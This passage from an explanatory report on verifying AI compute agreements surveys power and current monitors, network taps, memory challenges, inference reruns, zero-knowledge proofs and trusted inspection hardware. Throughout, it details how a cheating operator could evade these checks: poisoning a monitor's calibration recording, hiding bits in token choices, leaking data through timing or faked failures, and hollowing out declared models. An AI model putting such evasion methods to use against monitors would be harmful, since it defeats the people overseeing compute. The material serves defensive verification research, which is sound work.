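A can look for departures from what B declared, so that it doesn't have to anticipate every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 in three states (idle, processing prompts and generating text), then built a monitor that flags anything else. This is harder to evade because B has to make training look like the declared job, not just unlike training.

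The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. In a separate test, Kimpson alternated training with inference, and the monitor caught all 188 training episodes, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is good for a single chip, but 100,000 monitors would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so A would have to look for patterns across many chips before investigating.

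The test used one small model, and Kimpson didn't adjust the disguises to defeat this monitor. He also left out the interleaved small updates that had caused the most trouble for earlier classifiers. An alarm doesn't prove that B was training, because any undeclared job, even a harmless one, sets it off.

The recording of honest work is the most attractive target for B. A has to make it on B's chips, and B may secretly train while A is recording. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed all of the best-disguised training. It still raised no alarm on declared work and caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so an ordinary test wouldn't have exposed the fault.

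A therefore has to control what the chip runs during the recording, and later test the monitor with well-disguised training. A also has to record on several days, because a reference from a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same honest work on other days. Every new declared workload needs its own recording, which could become a burden at a site that serves many models.

The H200 in both current-probe experiments belonged to a test facility run by Amodo, the company that builds verification hardware.

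### One meter for the whole site

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive and intrusive. A could more easily meter the power entering a rack or a building, but the work of individual chips is much harder to see there. Large training runs still leave a pattern in the site's power draw, which rises and falls about once a second as thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results.

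*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a site. The rhythm of real training drifts when chips overheat or the network slows, so the paper used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes when the meter took at least two readings a second. The false-alarm rate was 1% per five-minute window, or about three false alarms a day.

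Of the eight disguises tested, only large variations in the amount of work per training step defeated the method. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, while the false-alarm rate for a day's observation fell to 0.1%. With this disguise, models in small training experiments also needed 93% to 267% more compute to learn equally well. If an agreement limits total operations, B would therefore use roughly two to four times as much of its hidden capacity to get the same model.

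These power figures come entirely from simulation, and other equipment with a similar power rhythm can cause false alarms. In the simulated data centre, the main job takes 90% of the peak power for AI work, so the results apply to a site that has largely switched from inference to training. A needs much more sensitive detection than this to enforce a strict limit, which B could break with 1% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site.

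### Where to put network taps

Network taps can reduce how much stays hidden by capturing the data that chips exchange during training. According to Baker and colleagues, taps on the connections between a chip and its memory, or between neighbouring chips, would reveal the most but be very difficult to install. Taps on a server's network card or on the switches that connect servers are easier to install, but they miss everything that happens inside the server.

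If the agreement limits only large training runs, it matters little that A can't see what happens inside one server. At the training speed assumed earlier, a server with eight H100s would take almost ten years to perform 10^24 operations, and a group of 100 chips would take about 289 days. The limit therefore helps determine where A needs taps. Under the strictest proposed limit, if A put taps between groups of 100 chips, B would gain very little by training inside a group. Those taps wouldn't be enough to enforce a ban on all training, since B could make small changes to an existing model with just one server.

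The taps can record random samples of the data, or a hash of everything that passes. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the taps use circuits that nobody can reprogram. These circuits process the structure of the network traffic without interpreting its content. A receives only hashes and B keeps the data, as with the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose. How A can check that data without reading B's secrets is a separate problem.

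A could also limit how much data B's chips can exchange. Efficient inference needs fast connections within groups of dozens to a few hundred chips, but very little traffic between groups. Large-scale training, however, needs fast connections among thousands of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests arranging chips in small groups with only slow links between them. Inspectors could check the cables and use cameras to detect changes. The paper rates this approach as highly feasible within one to two years.

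The protection that slow links provide depends on how often training has to exchange data. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each exchange carries 2 bytes per weight, or 200 gigabytes. A link that carries 1 gigabyte a second would need 200 seconds for each exchange. If the chips exchanged data after every second of calculation, training would take about 200 times as long. If they exchanged it only once an hour, the delay would add less than 6%. Slow links therefore greatly delay ordinary training but only slightly delay methods that rarely exchange data. Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to compute governance.

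Taps and slow links also fail if B has another path. If taps cover 99% of the links, B can send all the forbidden traffic over the remaining 1%. In this example, one untapped link carrying 50 gigabytes a second would complete the exchange in four seconds. If training exchanges data only once a day, a technician carrying storage drives between buildings might be enough.

A therefore has to cover every path out of the monitored area, including those that don't look like network connections. The working draft calls for continuous monitoring of the taps' cables, the site's outer boundary, everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices they handle. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio signals and sound coming from B's servers. They would send A only an alarm, so that A couldn't use them as a new way to spy. B can still try to hide forbidden data inside permitted traffic, and a tap alone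 can't detect this.

### Filling the spare memory

A could instead try to leave B no memory for a hidden job. Training has to store the model's weights and intermediate results, so A could fill whatever memory the declared work doesn't need. Baker and colleagues suggest that a network tap with its own channel into the cluster could check that most of the memory holds data such as random numbers.

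A memory challenge might work as follows:

1. A sends enough random data to fill the spare memory. B can't compress random data or produce it again from a short formula.
2. At an unpredictable time, A sends a new random number.
3. The chip has to return a hash of that number combined with the stored data before a short deadline.
4. A calculates the same hash from its own copy. If the answers match and the reply was fast enough, the data was still in the chip's memory or very close to it.

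The deadline prevents B from moving the random data elsewhere to make room for training. Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 3,000 gigabytes a second, and a connection to outside storage that carries 60 gigabytes a second. Reading all 80 gigabytes from its own memory would take 27 milliseconds, but fetching them from outside would take 1.3 seconds. B could still keep about 2% of the data outside and fetch it while the chip read the rest.

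Neighbouring chips are a bigger risk because they have faster connections. If one carried 900 gigabytes a second, B could keep nearly a quarter of one chip's data on its neighbour and still meet the deadline. A would have to challenge all the connected chips at once, so that none had room for another's data.

The timing also has to be unpredictable. If A challenges each chip at a random time each hour, and B removes the data from one chip for six minutes, B has a 10% chance of being caught. If B does this on 30 chips and A times each challenge independently, the chance of catching at least one is about 96%. A could meet both requirements by challenging all the chips in a connected group at once, at a random time chosen separately for each group.

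A proof of secure erasure uses the same method for another purpose. If A's random data fills all of a device's memory, whatever was there before must be gone. A could use this to remove a secretly trained model, or to ensure that equipment used in an inspection doesn't retain B's data. The proof only works if A knows every place where the device can store information. A server has disks, a main processor with its own memory, and network cards, and B could save a copy on any component that A left out. Wiping a single small device is therefore much easier to verify than wiping an AI cluster.

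*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests that don't require trusted firmware. One checks whether data is in a chip's own memory. The others give the chip puzzles that take a known amount of computation, including large matrix multiplications like those in AI models. If the chip takes longer than expected, it may be busy with something else. Monfared and colleagues measured response times and found that other work changed them in ways that could reveal patterns of use.

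But they describe these tests as rough indicators of use, not as proofs that would hold against any attacker. B could pause a hidden job to answer a puzzle, or pass the puzzle to an idle chip nearby. The puzzles also consume power and computing time that legitimate work could use.

Such tests have therefore not yet been shown to withstand a determined cheat in a real cluster. An experiment would need servers handling real inference requests, so that their memory needs change from second to second, and a red team free to use every storage device and connection inside the monitored area. The results should include how much memory the red team freed without missing a deadline and how often honest servers failed the test. To test secure erasure, the organisers could hide a known file on the servers before the wipe and see whether the red team could recover it afterwards.

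## Can records and proofs of computation be forged?

A can learn much more from a power meter if A can rerun B's declared work, but A has to rely on B to say what that work was. B could invent records, alter them later or leave things out. Hashes and reruns make a record hard to invent or alter, but they do little to reveal work that B never recorded.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

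Suppose a user sends a question to a model at B's site. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* follows such a request through its proposed system:

1. The question and the answer pass a network tap, which hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. A and B both receive the hashes and note the time. From then on, B can't alter the record unnoticed.
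2. B stores the plain data and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request.
3. Later, A picks some hashes at random. B can't know in advance which ones, so it has to keep good records of everything.
4. B feeds the matching data, and a description of how it ran the request, into a sealed room at its own site. Each side has its own computers there, which hash the data again. If B has substituted other data, the hashes won't match.
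5. The computers run the request again and compare the result with the recorded answer. This exposes a false description, for example if B names an approved model but ran a different one.
6. If the computers agree, they release a verdict, which normally reveals only whether the sampled records passed.

Under the draft, B fails the challenge if it can't produce data that match a hash, whatever the reason. This is harsh on an operator whose disk broke, but B can protect itself cheaply by keeping two copies of each record. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and copies fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million.

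If B's declaration is false, the data match the hash but every rerun gives a different answer from the record. This will probably happen for many requests, because B has to misdescribe a lot of work to gain much. Faulty hardware can cause the same mismatch, but a stray memory error usually affects one request, and a defective chip affects only the work that ran on it, so A can check other samples from the same chip. If the checking computer was at fault, a rerun on another machine should match the record.

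When the two sides' computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the parties investigate. A could leak one bit of B's data by rigging its computer to disagree, so the parties need to agree in advance on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

AI chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

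A chip splits long sums among many small circuits. Servers process several users' requests in batches, and the software may split the sums differently when the batch size changes. The split also varies between chip models and software versions. Occasionally, software adds partial results in the order they arrive, which is unpredictable.

Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly equal candidates the model chooses, after which the rest of the answer diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

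Any difference that A accepts gives B room to hide something. If A would accept either of two tokens, B can send a hidden bit past the network tap by choosing one token to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. If A can't tell a model that uses 4-bit numbers from the declared 16-bit version, B can run the 4-bit version and use the saved chip time for training.

### Measuring the difference

DiFR makes the tolerance small by fixing the randomness. A model usually gives each candidate token *i* a score ℓ_i, and the software adds random noise g_i, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T. It then picks the token with the highest total:

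z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

The noise comes from a seed. If B records the seed, A can generate the same noise, so any remaining disagreement must come from the scores. A then calculates

d = z(token A would choose) − z(token B recorded)

The result is zero if the tokens agree, small if they were nearly tied, and large if B's token was implausible. A averages this result over many tokens. A doesn't have to generate the answer again, because the model can score every position of the recorded text in one pass. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the text, and a mismatch at one token doesn't affect the comparison at later ones.

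Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a 4-bit version from the declared model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

If B also saved a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit version. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model generated it. B could write any text, run the model over it and record the fingerprint.

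The method weakens when A has to allow for different hardware and software. For the largest model, it could no longer reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 once the honest examples came from several setups. One common program for running models differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit memory did, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison for that model. Under an agreement, A and B would have to negotiate which setups count as honest, and a longer list would give B more room to cheat.

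Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much hidden data fits inside the tolerance. They consider an attacker who controls a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights inside ordinary answers. If the checker would accept any of *n* tokens at a position, the attacker can hide at most log₂(*n*) bits there. For a model with 30 billion weights, this came to less than 0.5% of the information the answers could carry. They estimate that extracting a 1-terabyte model, which would otherwise take about a day and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic, would take more than 200 days with the check in place.

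In an agreement, the attacker would be B, trying to get undeclared data past A's taps. At that rate, B could send at most 5 gigabytes a day, so a single exchange of 200 gigabytes, as in the earlier training example, would take at least 40 days. That is too slow for B to train one model across several sites, but B could slowly move out a finished model of that size.

These limits assume complete logs, unpredictable sampling and no other channel for getting data out. The paper also gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. At a million checks a day, the first rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day and the second would produce 100.

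### Repeating every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that A needn't accept any difference at all. Cankaya, who works at MIRI and also wrote the working draft, found that repeated runs matched to the last bit if five things stayed the same:

- the chip model
- the exact weights
- the way the software divides the work among chips
- the software versions
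- the batch size at each step

The exceptions were some models in compressed integer formats, whose software added partial results in the order they arrived. Of the five, only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one integer per step.

The rounding is then evidence of what B ran. If B declares a batch of eight requests but the recorded result fits only a batch of nine, B may have run an undeclared request alongside the others. In Cankaya's tests, changing the number format left the largest traces, while batch size was among the smaller influences.

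A doesn't need B's type of chip for the rerun. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding in several Nvidia chips. In one test on a block of a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, he estimates that rerunning 3,200 typical requests a day would take the raw computing power of about 3 server processors, and rerunning 32,000 very long requests a day would take about 275. Imitating the rounding would raise both figures at least tenfold, but they would still be small compared with the computing power of a large AI site.

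The traces of batch size can disappear, though. When a model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size no longer affected the result, so an extra request would have gone unnoticed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has built software for its V4 models that gives the same result at every batch size. This makes reruns simpler but removes the evidence of hidden requests. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that preserves this evidence.

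Recording the batch size may not be enough either. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs gave identical results, but in one 8-bit format the results depended on the content of the other inputs in the batch. Cankaya saw no such effect in his tests. Where it occurs, B would have to record whole batches.

A reader of the working draft objected that repeating a computation exactly requires every piece of software to support it, and that any update could break it. Monitored chips might then become so awkward to use that even honest users would move their work elsewhere. Cankaya replied that inference software already repeats computations exactly by default. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

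For a site that has promised to run only inference, exact replay seems the better choice, because it leaves no tolerance to negotiate or exploit. The evidence is still narrow, since Cankaya's imitation program covers only Nvidia chips and can't yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, in which each token passes through only part of the model. Statistical comparison is a useful fallback for sites with mixed hardware.

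### Records of training

If an agreement allows some training, A may want proof that a model came from the declared data and code. Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning" in 2021. The developer saves snapshots of the weights during training, along with the data and settings used between snapshots. A verifier reruns the training from one snapshot and checks that the result is close enough to the next. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to compute agreements. Chips would log hashes of the weights they held, and the developer would have to supply a "training transcript" that accounted for them. Other researchers have shown that a cheat could forge some proofs of learning without doing the training they described.

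The snapshots take up a lot of space. Hourly snapshots of a 200-gigabyte model over 90 days would need about 430 terabytes. Reruns are also slow. One hour of training on 10,000 chips would take about 100 hours to repeat on 100 chips.

B could make the test shorter by committing to a hash of the weights after every step. When A picked a step, B would regenerate the weights from the last snapshot, and the checking computers would rerun only that step. But this works only if the training repeats exactly. Random sampling would also probably miss a single false step at which B swapped in weights from a hidden run.

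Training is harder to repeat than inference because its backward pass often adds partial results in the order they arrive. According to Cankaya, developers of leading models already prefer software that avoids this because it makes training more stable. However, his tests cover only inference, and Kimpson and colleagues say that proof-of-training protocols depend on the operator's cooperation. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about training, such as how much computation a run used, as a direction for future research. The working draft proposes starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

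This is less of a problem for the inference-only promise, because A only needs to know that B did no large-scale training at such a site, not how B trained a model there.

### Proofs without the data

A rerun requires B to bring its data and model into a room with A's computers. With a zero-knowledge proof, B can instead convince A that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. B publishes the model's architecture, meaning its number and type of layers, and a cryptographic commitment to its weights. For each sampled request, B supplies a proof that some set of weights matches the commitment and produces the given answer from the given question. A checks the proof on its own computer.

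These proofs take a lot of computation. According to the working draft, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At 40% of its peak speed, an A100 would run the pass itself in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took roughly 1,900 times as long.

Karvonen and colleagues cite a much longer estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, but it assumes a separate proof for each token. In an audit, B already has the whole answer, so one pass can cover all of it. The 803-second figure is therefore the better guide for audits.

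B also has to prove only the sampled requests. The draft estimates that at a site with 200,000 chips, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model of this size. If every proof passed, A could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs, if the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly as it did in the zkLLM tests, which stopped at 13 billion weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that research has been narrowing the gap, and that real-time proofs for leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

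Rounding is a problem for these proofs too, because they use whole-number arithmetic and their result can differ slightly from the chip's. Cankaya's program for imitating a chip's rounding might solve this, but running it inside a proof is still an open problem.

Gong, Liu and Li (2026) found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a proof can establish that an answer is correct for the committed weights without showing how much work produced it. For example, if a prover claims to have multiplied a number by 1 a thousand times, the result is correct even if the prover did none of the multiplications.

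Gong and colleagues describe an attack in which B declares a large model but chooses weights that make many layers pass their input through unchanged, or that leave most of a wide layer inactive. B then answers requests with the small model hidden inside and can still produce valid proofs for the large one. The researchers had in mind companies that charge for a bigger model than they run. Under a compute agreement, B could use the same method to make its chips look busy and use the spare time for training.

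The attack depends on the weights being private. In a rerun, the checking computers hold the weights and could search them for layers that do nothing. Inspectors could also run this search when they approve a model, and then accept proofs only for the approved weights. A rerun without this search might miss the attack, because the model gives the same answer whether or not those layers are run.

### Work that no record mentions

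Even a proof that did measure effort would cover only the work that B declared. Like a random sample of the log, it can't reveal a training job that B never recorded.

To rule out hidden work, A needs an account of all the time and capacity on the declared chips, which the working draft calls "resource accounting". Reruns show how much arithmetic and memory the recorded work needed, and a simulation of B's hardware shows how fast it could have run. A compares this with what the site produced over the same period. B then has to explain any time left over, using evidence such as power readings or memory challenges.

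Small errors in the expected speed matter a great deal. Suppose B claims that a site of 100,000 H100s runs its work at 38% of peak speed, which A accepts as normal, but the site actually runs at 42%. B would finish the declared work with about 9.5% of its chip time to spare, the equivalent of 9,500 chips. At the training speed assumed earlier, that many chips would reach the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 operations, in about three days. A should therefore make its own speed measurements, on the same type of chip and with software tuned as well as B could tune it.

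Accounting for chip time alone is also not enough. When a model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory while its arithmetic circuits sit idle. B could use those circuits by adding undeclared requests to the same batch, without making the declared work take much longer. The account therefore has to cover arithmetic, memory and data transfer separately, and include idle periods, failed jobs and repairs.

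A stricter limit requires a more complete account. Under the strictest limit, even 1% of the chips at such a site could be enough to violate it, so A would have to confirm that chips reported as off for repair were really off.

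## How can rivals trust the same inspection equipment?

The power meters, network taps and checking computers all stand in B's building, so A has reason to fear that B has altered them to report compliance whatever the chips are doing. B has reason to fear that A built them to copy B's model weights or customers' data. A precaution that reassures one side usually worries the other. If A seals a device to keep B out, B can't check it for a hidden transmitter, but if B is allowed to open it, B could also alter it. Letting B build the device would reassure B, but A would then have no reason to believe what it reports.

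### Why nobody can certify a finished chip

Both sides can examine a simple part before they install it, but this doesn't work for an advanced chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. An examiner could photograph one layer under a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next. In theory this would give a complete map of the chip, but the chip would no longer work, and there is no known way to prove that the next one is identical.

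Destroying a random sample helps only against some attacks. Suppose the parties take apart 100 of 10,000 chips and never miss an alteration. They will almost certainly detect an attack that needs 1,000 altered chips, but they have only a 1% chance of detecting one that needs a single altered chip, as a spying device might.

The examiners may also miss sabotage in the chips they inspect. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a circuit by changing only the traces of other elements mixed into the silicon, which leaves the layout intact and is almost undetectable even with an electron microscope. In a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, Ilhan and colleagues reviewed ways to check chips during design and manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. A saboteur could also hide a flaw in a circuit block that the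 designer licensed from another firm, or swap the silicon inside the package, and a software update can't repair either.

The parties can avoid some of this by using simpler chips. According to Harack and colleagues, examiners can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features. Such chips are too slow to train AI models but may be fast enough for a sensor. The two sides could also make a chip together in an older factory. Using the most advanced factories would expose the trade secrets of firms such as TSMC and Nvidia, and their governments would resist that.

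Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. A saboteur at the factory can't know which circuit the buyer will load, so a useful flaw is harder to plant. Military networks and stock exchanges already use FPGAs for this kind of work.

### What nuclear inspectors tried

Nuclear inspectors faced the same dilemma. An inspector wants to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead. The container's radiation can show this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement, analyses it out of the inspector's sight and shows only a yes or no.

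*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes two such systems. In CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), software that the parties developed together analysed readings from a radiation detector, running on simple hardware that both could inspect. TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) worked on a compressed version of the radiation spectrum, the record of how much radiation arrives at each energy. Its custom hardware performed one specific operation in an isolated enclosure. A programmable system can adapt to new objects, but fixed hardware gives inspectors less to check and leaves less that anyone can change later.

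In both systems, the yes-or-no result protects the host only if the device reveals nothing else, and it informs the inspector only if the electronics work as claimed. The host could rig the device to accept a decoy, or the inspector could rig it to store the full spectrum. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the inspector can't easily examine it, because it may still hold secrets and the host won't let the inspector take it home.

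The working draft reports that arms control researchers worked for three decades without building electronics that both sides could trust, apart from extremely simple chips. It quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. It recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make processors that two rival states can both trust.

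Inspection equipment is easier to check when it processes computer data than when it measures radiation. Radioactive decay is random, so two detectors never record exactly the same spectrum, but hashing the same data always gives the same result. B can therefore recompute every hash that A's device produces and notice a single wrong character.

### One message through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues build on this advantage in their Secure Gateway Device. Each side supplies a processor it trusts and can watch what the other's processor sends. The only parts both must trust are passive optical ones, above all the splitters. In the simplest type of splitter, the glass cores of two fibres are fused so that light from one also enters the other. This type contains no electronics, and an inspector can check it with a microscope.

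Suppose that a piece of an answer to a user is leaving B's site:

1. Before the message arrives, both sides' devices prepare random numbers. Each device commits to a number, then both reveal them and combine them. If A's number is 1011 and B's is 0110, they put a 1 wherever the digits differ and get 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's.
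2. The message reaches a processor called an active warden. It leaves the content alone but overwrites every part of the address label that the sender could have chosen freely, using the next random numbers in the queue. It sets unused padding to zero. Both sides see the output through splitters and can check that the warden used the right numbers.
3. The warden holds the message briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.
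4. A's processor hashes the content of a group of messages and sends the hash towards A.
5. The hash passes through a second timing device, which B controls. This stops A's processor from signalling to A by sending some hashes slightly early or late, or by altering the light.
6. A splitter gives B a copy of the hash, which B compares with its own calculation. Another splitter lets A's processor check that B's timing device passed the hash on unchanged.

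Steps 2 and 3 protect A from hidden messages sent by B's chips. For example, network software picks a port number for each new connection. A sender that chose between two port numbers could pass one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. Random numbers from one side alone wouldn't solve this, because that side could hide messages in them. Steps 5 and 6 protect B from A's processor while letting A confirm that B hasn't tampered with the hashes.

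A might also guess what B's hashes stand for. Nobody can reverse a hash, but A could hash every likely message and look for a match. If each hash covered one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, A could compute every possible hash in advance and read B's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try about 5 × 10^20 guesses in a month. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, that is enough to identify sequences of just under seven tokens. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over many messages, since guessing the contents of a hash that covers 100 messages is far beyond what is feasible.

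### What still gets through

The gateway can't remove information that B hides in the content of the answers. If A's reruns have to tolerate small rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that B can hide about 0.1 bits per token without detection. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. The earlier estimate of more than 200 days assumed far less traffic. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and B controls every answer, but it strengthens the case for reruns that match exactly.

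B can also send a little information by faking breakdowns. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3 training, a site of this size would have about 96 chip failures a day. By choosing where to cut off each interrupted answer, B could convey up to 13 bits per answer if answers run to 8,000 tokens. That comes to roughly 1,000 bits a day, which is too little to move a model but enough to report whether a secret experiment worked.

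The inspection also depends on all data leaving the site through the gateway. Chips can leak data through radio waves, sound or the power supply. The working draft gives priority to radio and power lines, which could carry the most data, and proposes jamming and filters. It aims to keep hidden channels below about a kilobit a second, because reaching zero is much harder. At that rate, B would need about 250 years to move a 1-terabyte model, though it could still send about 10 megabytes of text a day.

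Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other researchers have built active wardens that work at that speed, but for an owner who trusted the equipment. Adding the cross-checks between two hostile parties remains untested. One open problem is how a processor that detects a mismatch can raise an alarm that a hostile state can't block.

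### Three computers in a guarded room

A tap only has to compute hashes, so its logic can stay very simple. The computers that open B's records and rerun its work have to be powerful and programmable, which gives attackers many more ways to compromise them. The working draft puts at least three of these computers in the sealed room at B's site: one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one from a third party. Each comes from a different supply chain, runs different software and connects to the outside only through the controlled links. Splitters give every computer the same inputs, and nothing leaves the room until their outputs match.

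These trusted computers don't have to be fast, because a small one can send the heavy calculation to an ordinary AI chip that nobody trusts. It gives the chip the inputs but not the result that B claimed, then compares the chip's output with that result itself. Without the claimed result, a rigged chip can't fake a match, so it has to do the calculation.

The arrangement is weakest if all three computers share a flaw. B could then prepare a record that fools them in the same way, and their agreement would make the false verdict look more reliable. The remedy is to share as little code and as few components as possible, but this is hard because all three have to run the same AI models and produce identical results, which encourages their builders to use the same tools. There is also little practical experience to draw on. SAFER PATH, an earlier design for computing safely on suspect processors,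 depended on physically different processors for its security, but its prototype ran on 30 identical ones on a single chip.

Keeping the outputs short limits the damage from a shared flaw. If the room can release only a verdict and a list of hashes that A already has, even three compromised computers can leak little information about B's secrets.

If the computers disagree, a two-to-one split suggests which one to examine first. But the majority shouldn't decide the verdict, because A and a friendly third party could then outvote B's computer and release B's data. Requiring all three to agree protects B, but lets B block an unwelcome verdict by making its own computer malfunction. The agreed limit on disagreements therefore has to apply to B's computer as well as A's.

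The limit has to be low because a disagreement can carry more than one bit. Suppose the room handles 1,000 audits a day and A's computer may spoil one of them. By choosing which one, it can convey about 10 bits a day, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 days. The working draft warns that even single-digit leaks from this room could matter, whereas the rest of the site can tolerate a slow leak. The room may be as small as three server racks, which makes such strict protection more practical than it would be for a whole data centre.

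Investigating a faulty computer raises the same problem as the nuclear information barrier. A would like to check the machine for tampering in its own laboratory, but the machine has held B's data, so B will want it wiped or destroyed before it leaves the room. That could remove the evidence. The parties could agree to examine the machine inside the room with both sides present, and to keep the machine and the tools there permanently.

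### A neutral data centre instead

Harack and colleagues also prefer equipment outside the AI chip, but they are more hopeful about devices that both sides can trust. They propose devices built for a single task, such as making commitments to network traffic. Because these devices don't need the most advanced chips, the parties could test them after production or make them together. Harack and colleagues think this might take as little as several months of focused effort. If the parties can't find one device they both trust, Harack and colleagues suggest installing two or more independently designed devices that must produce the same commitments, which is similar to Cankaya and colleagues' approach.

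The schemes differ more in where A's checks happen. Harack and colleagues would send the sampled records, encrypted, to a data centre that A and B build, guard and monitor together, preferably in a country close to neither. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. Either side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the centre's memory if it feared an attack.

| | Working draft | Harack and colleagues |
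|---|---|---|
| Monitoring devices | Each side checks the other's | Simple devices that both sides test or build together |
| Where the records are checked | Sealed room at B's site | Jointly run centre, preferably in a neutral country |
| What leaves B's site | Hashes and verdicts | Hashes, and encrypted copies of sampled records |
| Places to guard against leaks | Possibly one room at every site | One centre or a few |
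| Main weakness | B controls the building around A's computers | Many secrets in one place, which the host state could seize |

A neutral centre would be easier for A to trust, and it could hold tests that A doesn't want B to see, but valuable data would have to leave B's country. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that such a centre faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution. It is also unclear how the two governments could continuously monitor a centre with no outside connections, since monitoring sends information out.

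For routine checks on a rival's most valuable models, a room at B's site seems the better choice, because a failure there exposes one site's records instead of everybody's. The neutral centre could be more useful for disputes. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could examine a few records there and report only one bit per judgment. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might be barred from working for any government or major AI firm for some years or, in an extreme case, have to live in isolation.

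### Seals, cameras and guards

Both schemes still need someone to make sure that nobody opens the devices, swaps them or runs a cable around them. Seals are the cheapest way to do this. For instance, an inspector could glue glitter over a screw, photograph the random pattern and check at the next visit that it hasn't changed.

Seals protect better when B has to open more of them. Suppose B can repair a broken seal so well that an inspector notices only half the time. If B has to open ten servers, and the inspector's chance of noticing each repair is independent of the others, the inspector will notice at least one repair 99.9% of the time. If B needs to open only one network tap, the chance is 50%. A site may have thousands of AI chips but only a few taps and one evaluation room, so seals protect the monitoring equipment less well than they protect the chips.

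The 50% in this example is invented. Before relying on a seal, the parties would need a real figure from the same kind of blind test used for chip enclosures. Harack and colleagues leave a full assessment of tamper resistance outside their scope, but they warn that such resistance is very difficult to achieve against a state that will spend significant time and money.

Cameras and other sensors can watch the few critical devices all the time, but they could also expose B's data. A camera might film a screen, and someone could use power readings taken 1,000 times a second to extract data even from a chip in its protected mode. Harack and colleagues consider averaged readings much safer, and suggest processing sensor data under the same privacy protections as B's other records.

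Guards can respond to things that no sensor was designed to detect, but either side might recruit them. If A and B each choose a guard for every shift, neither side can reach the equipment or plant anything without winning over the other's guard.

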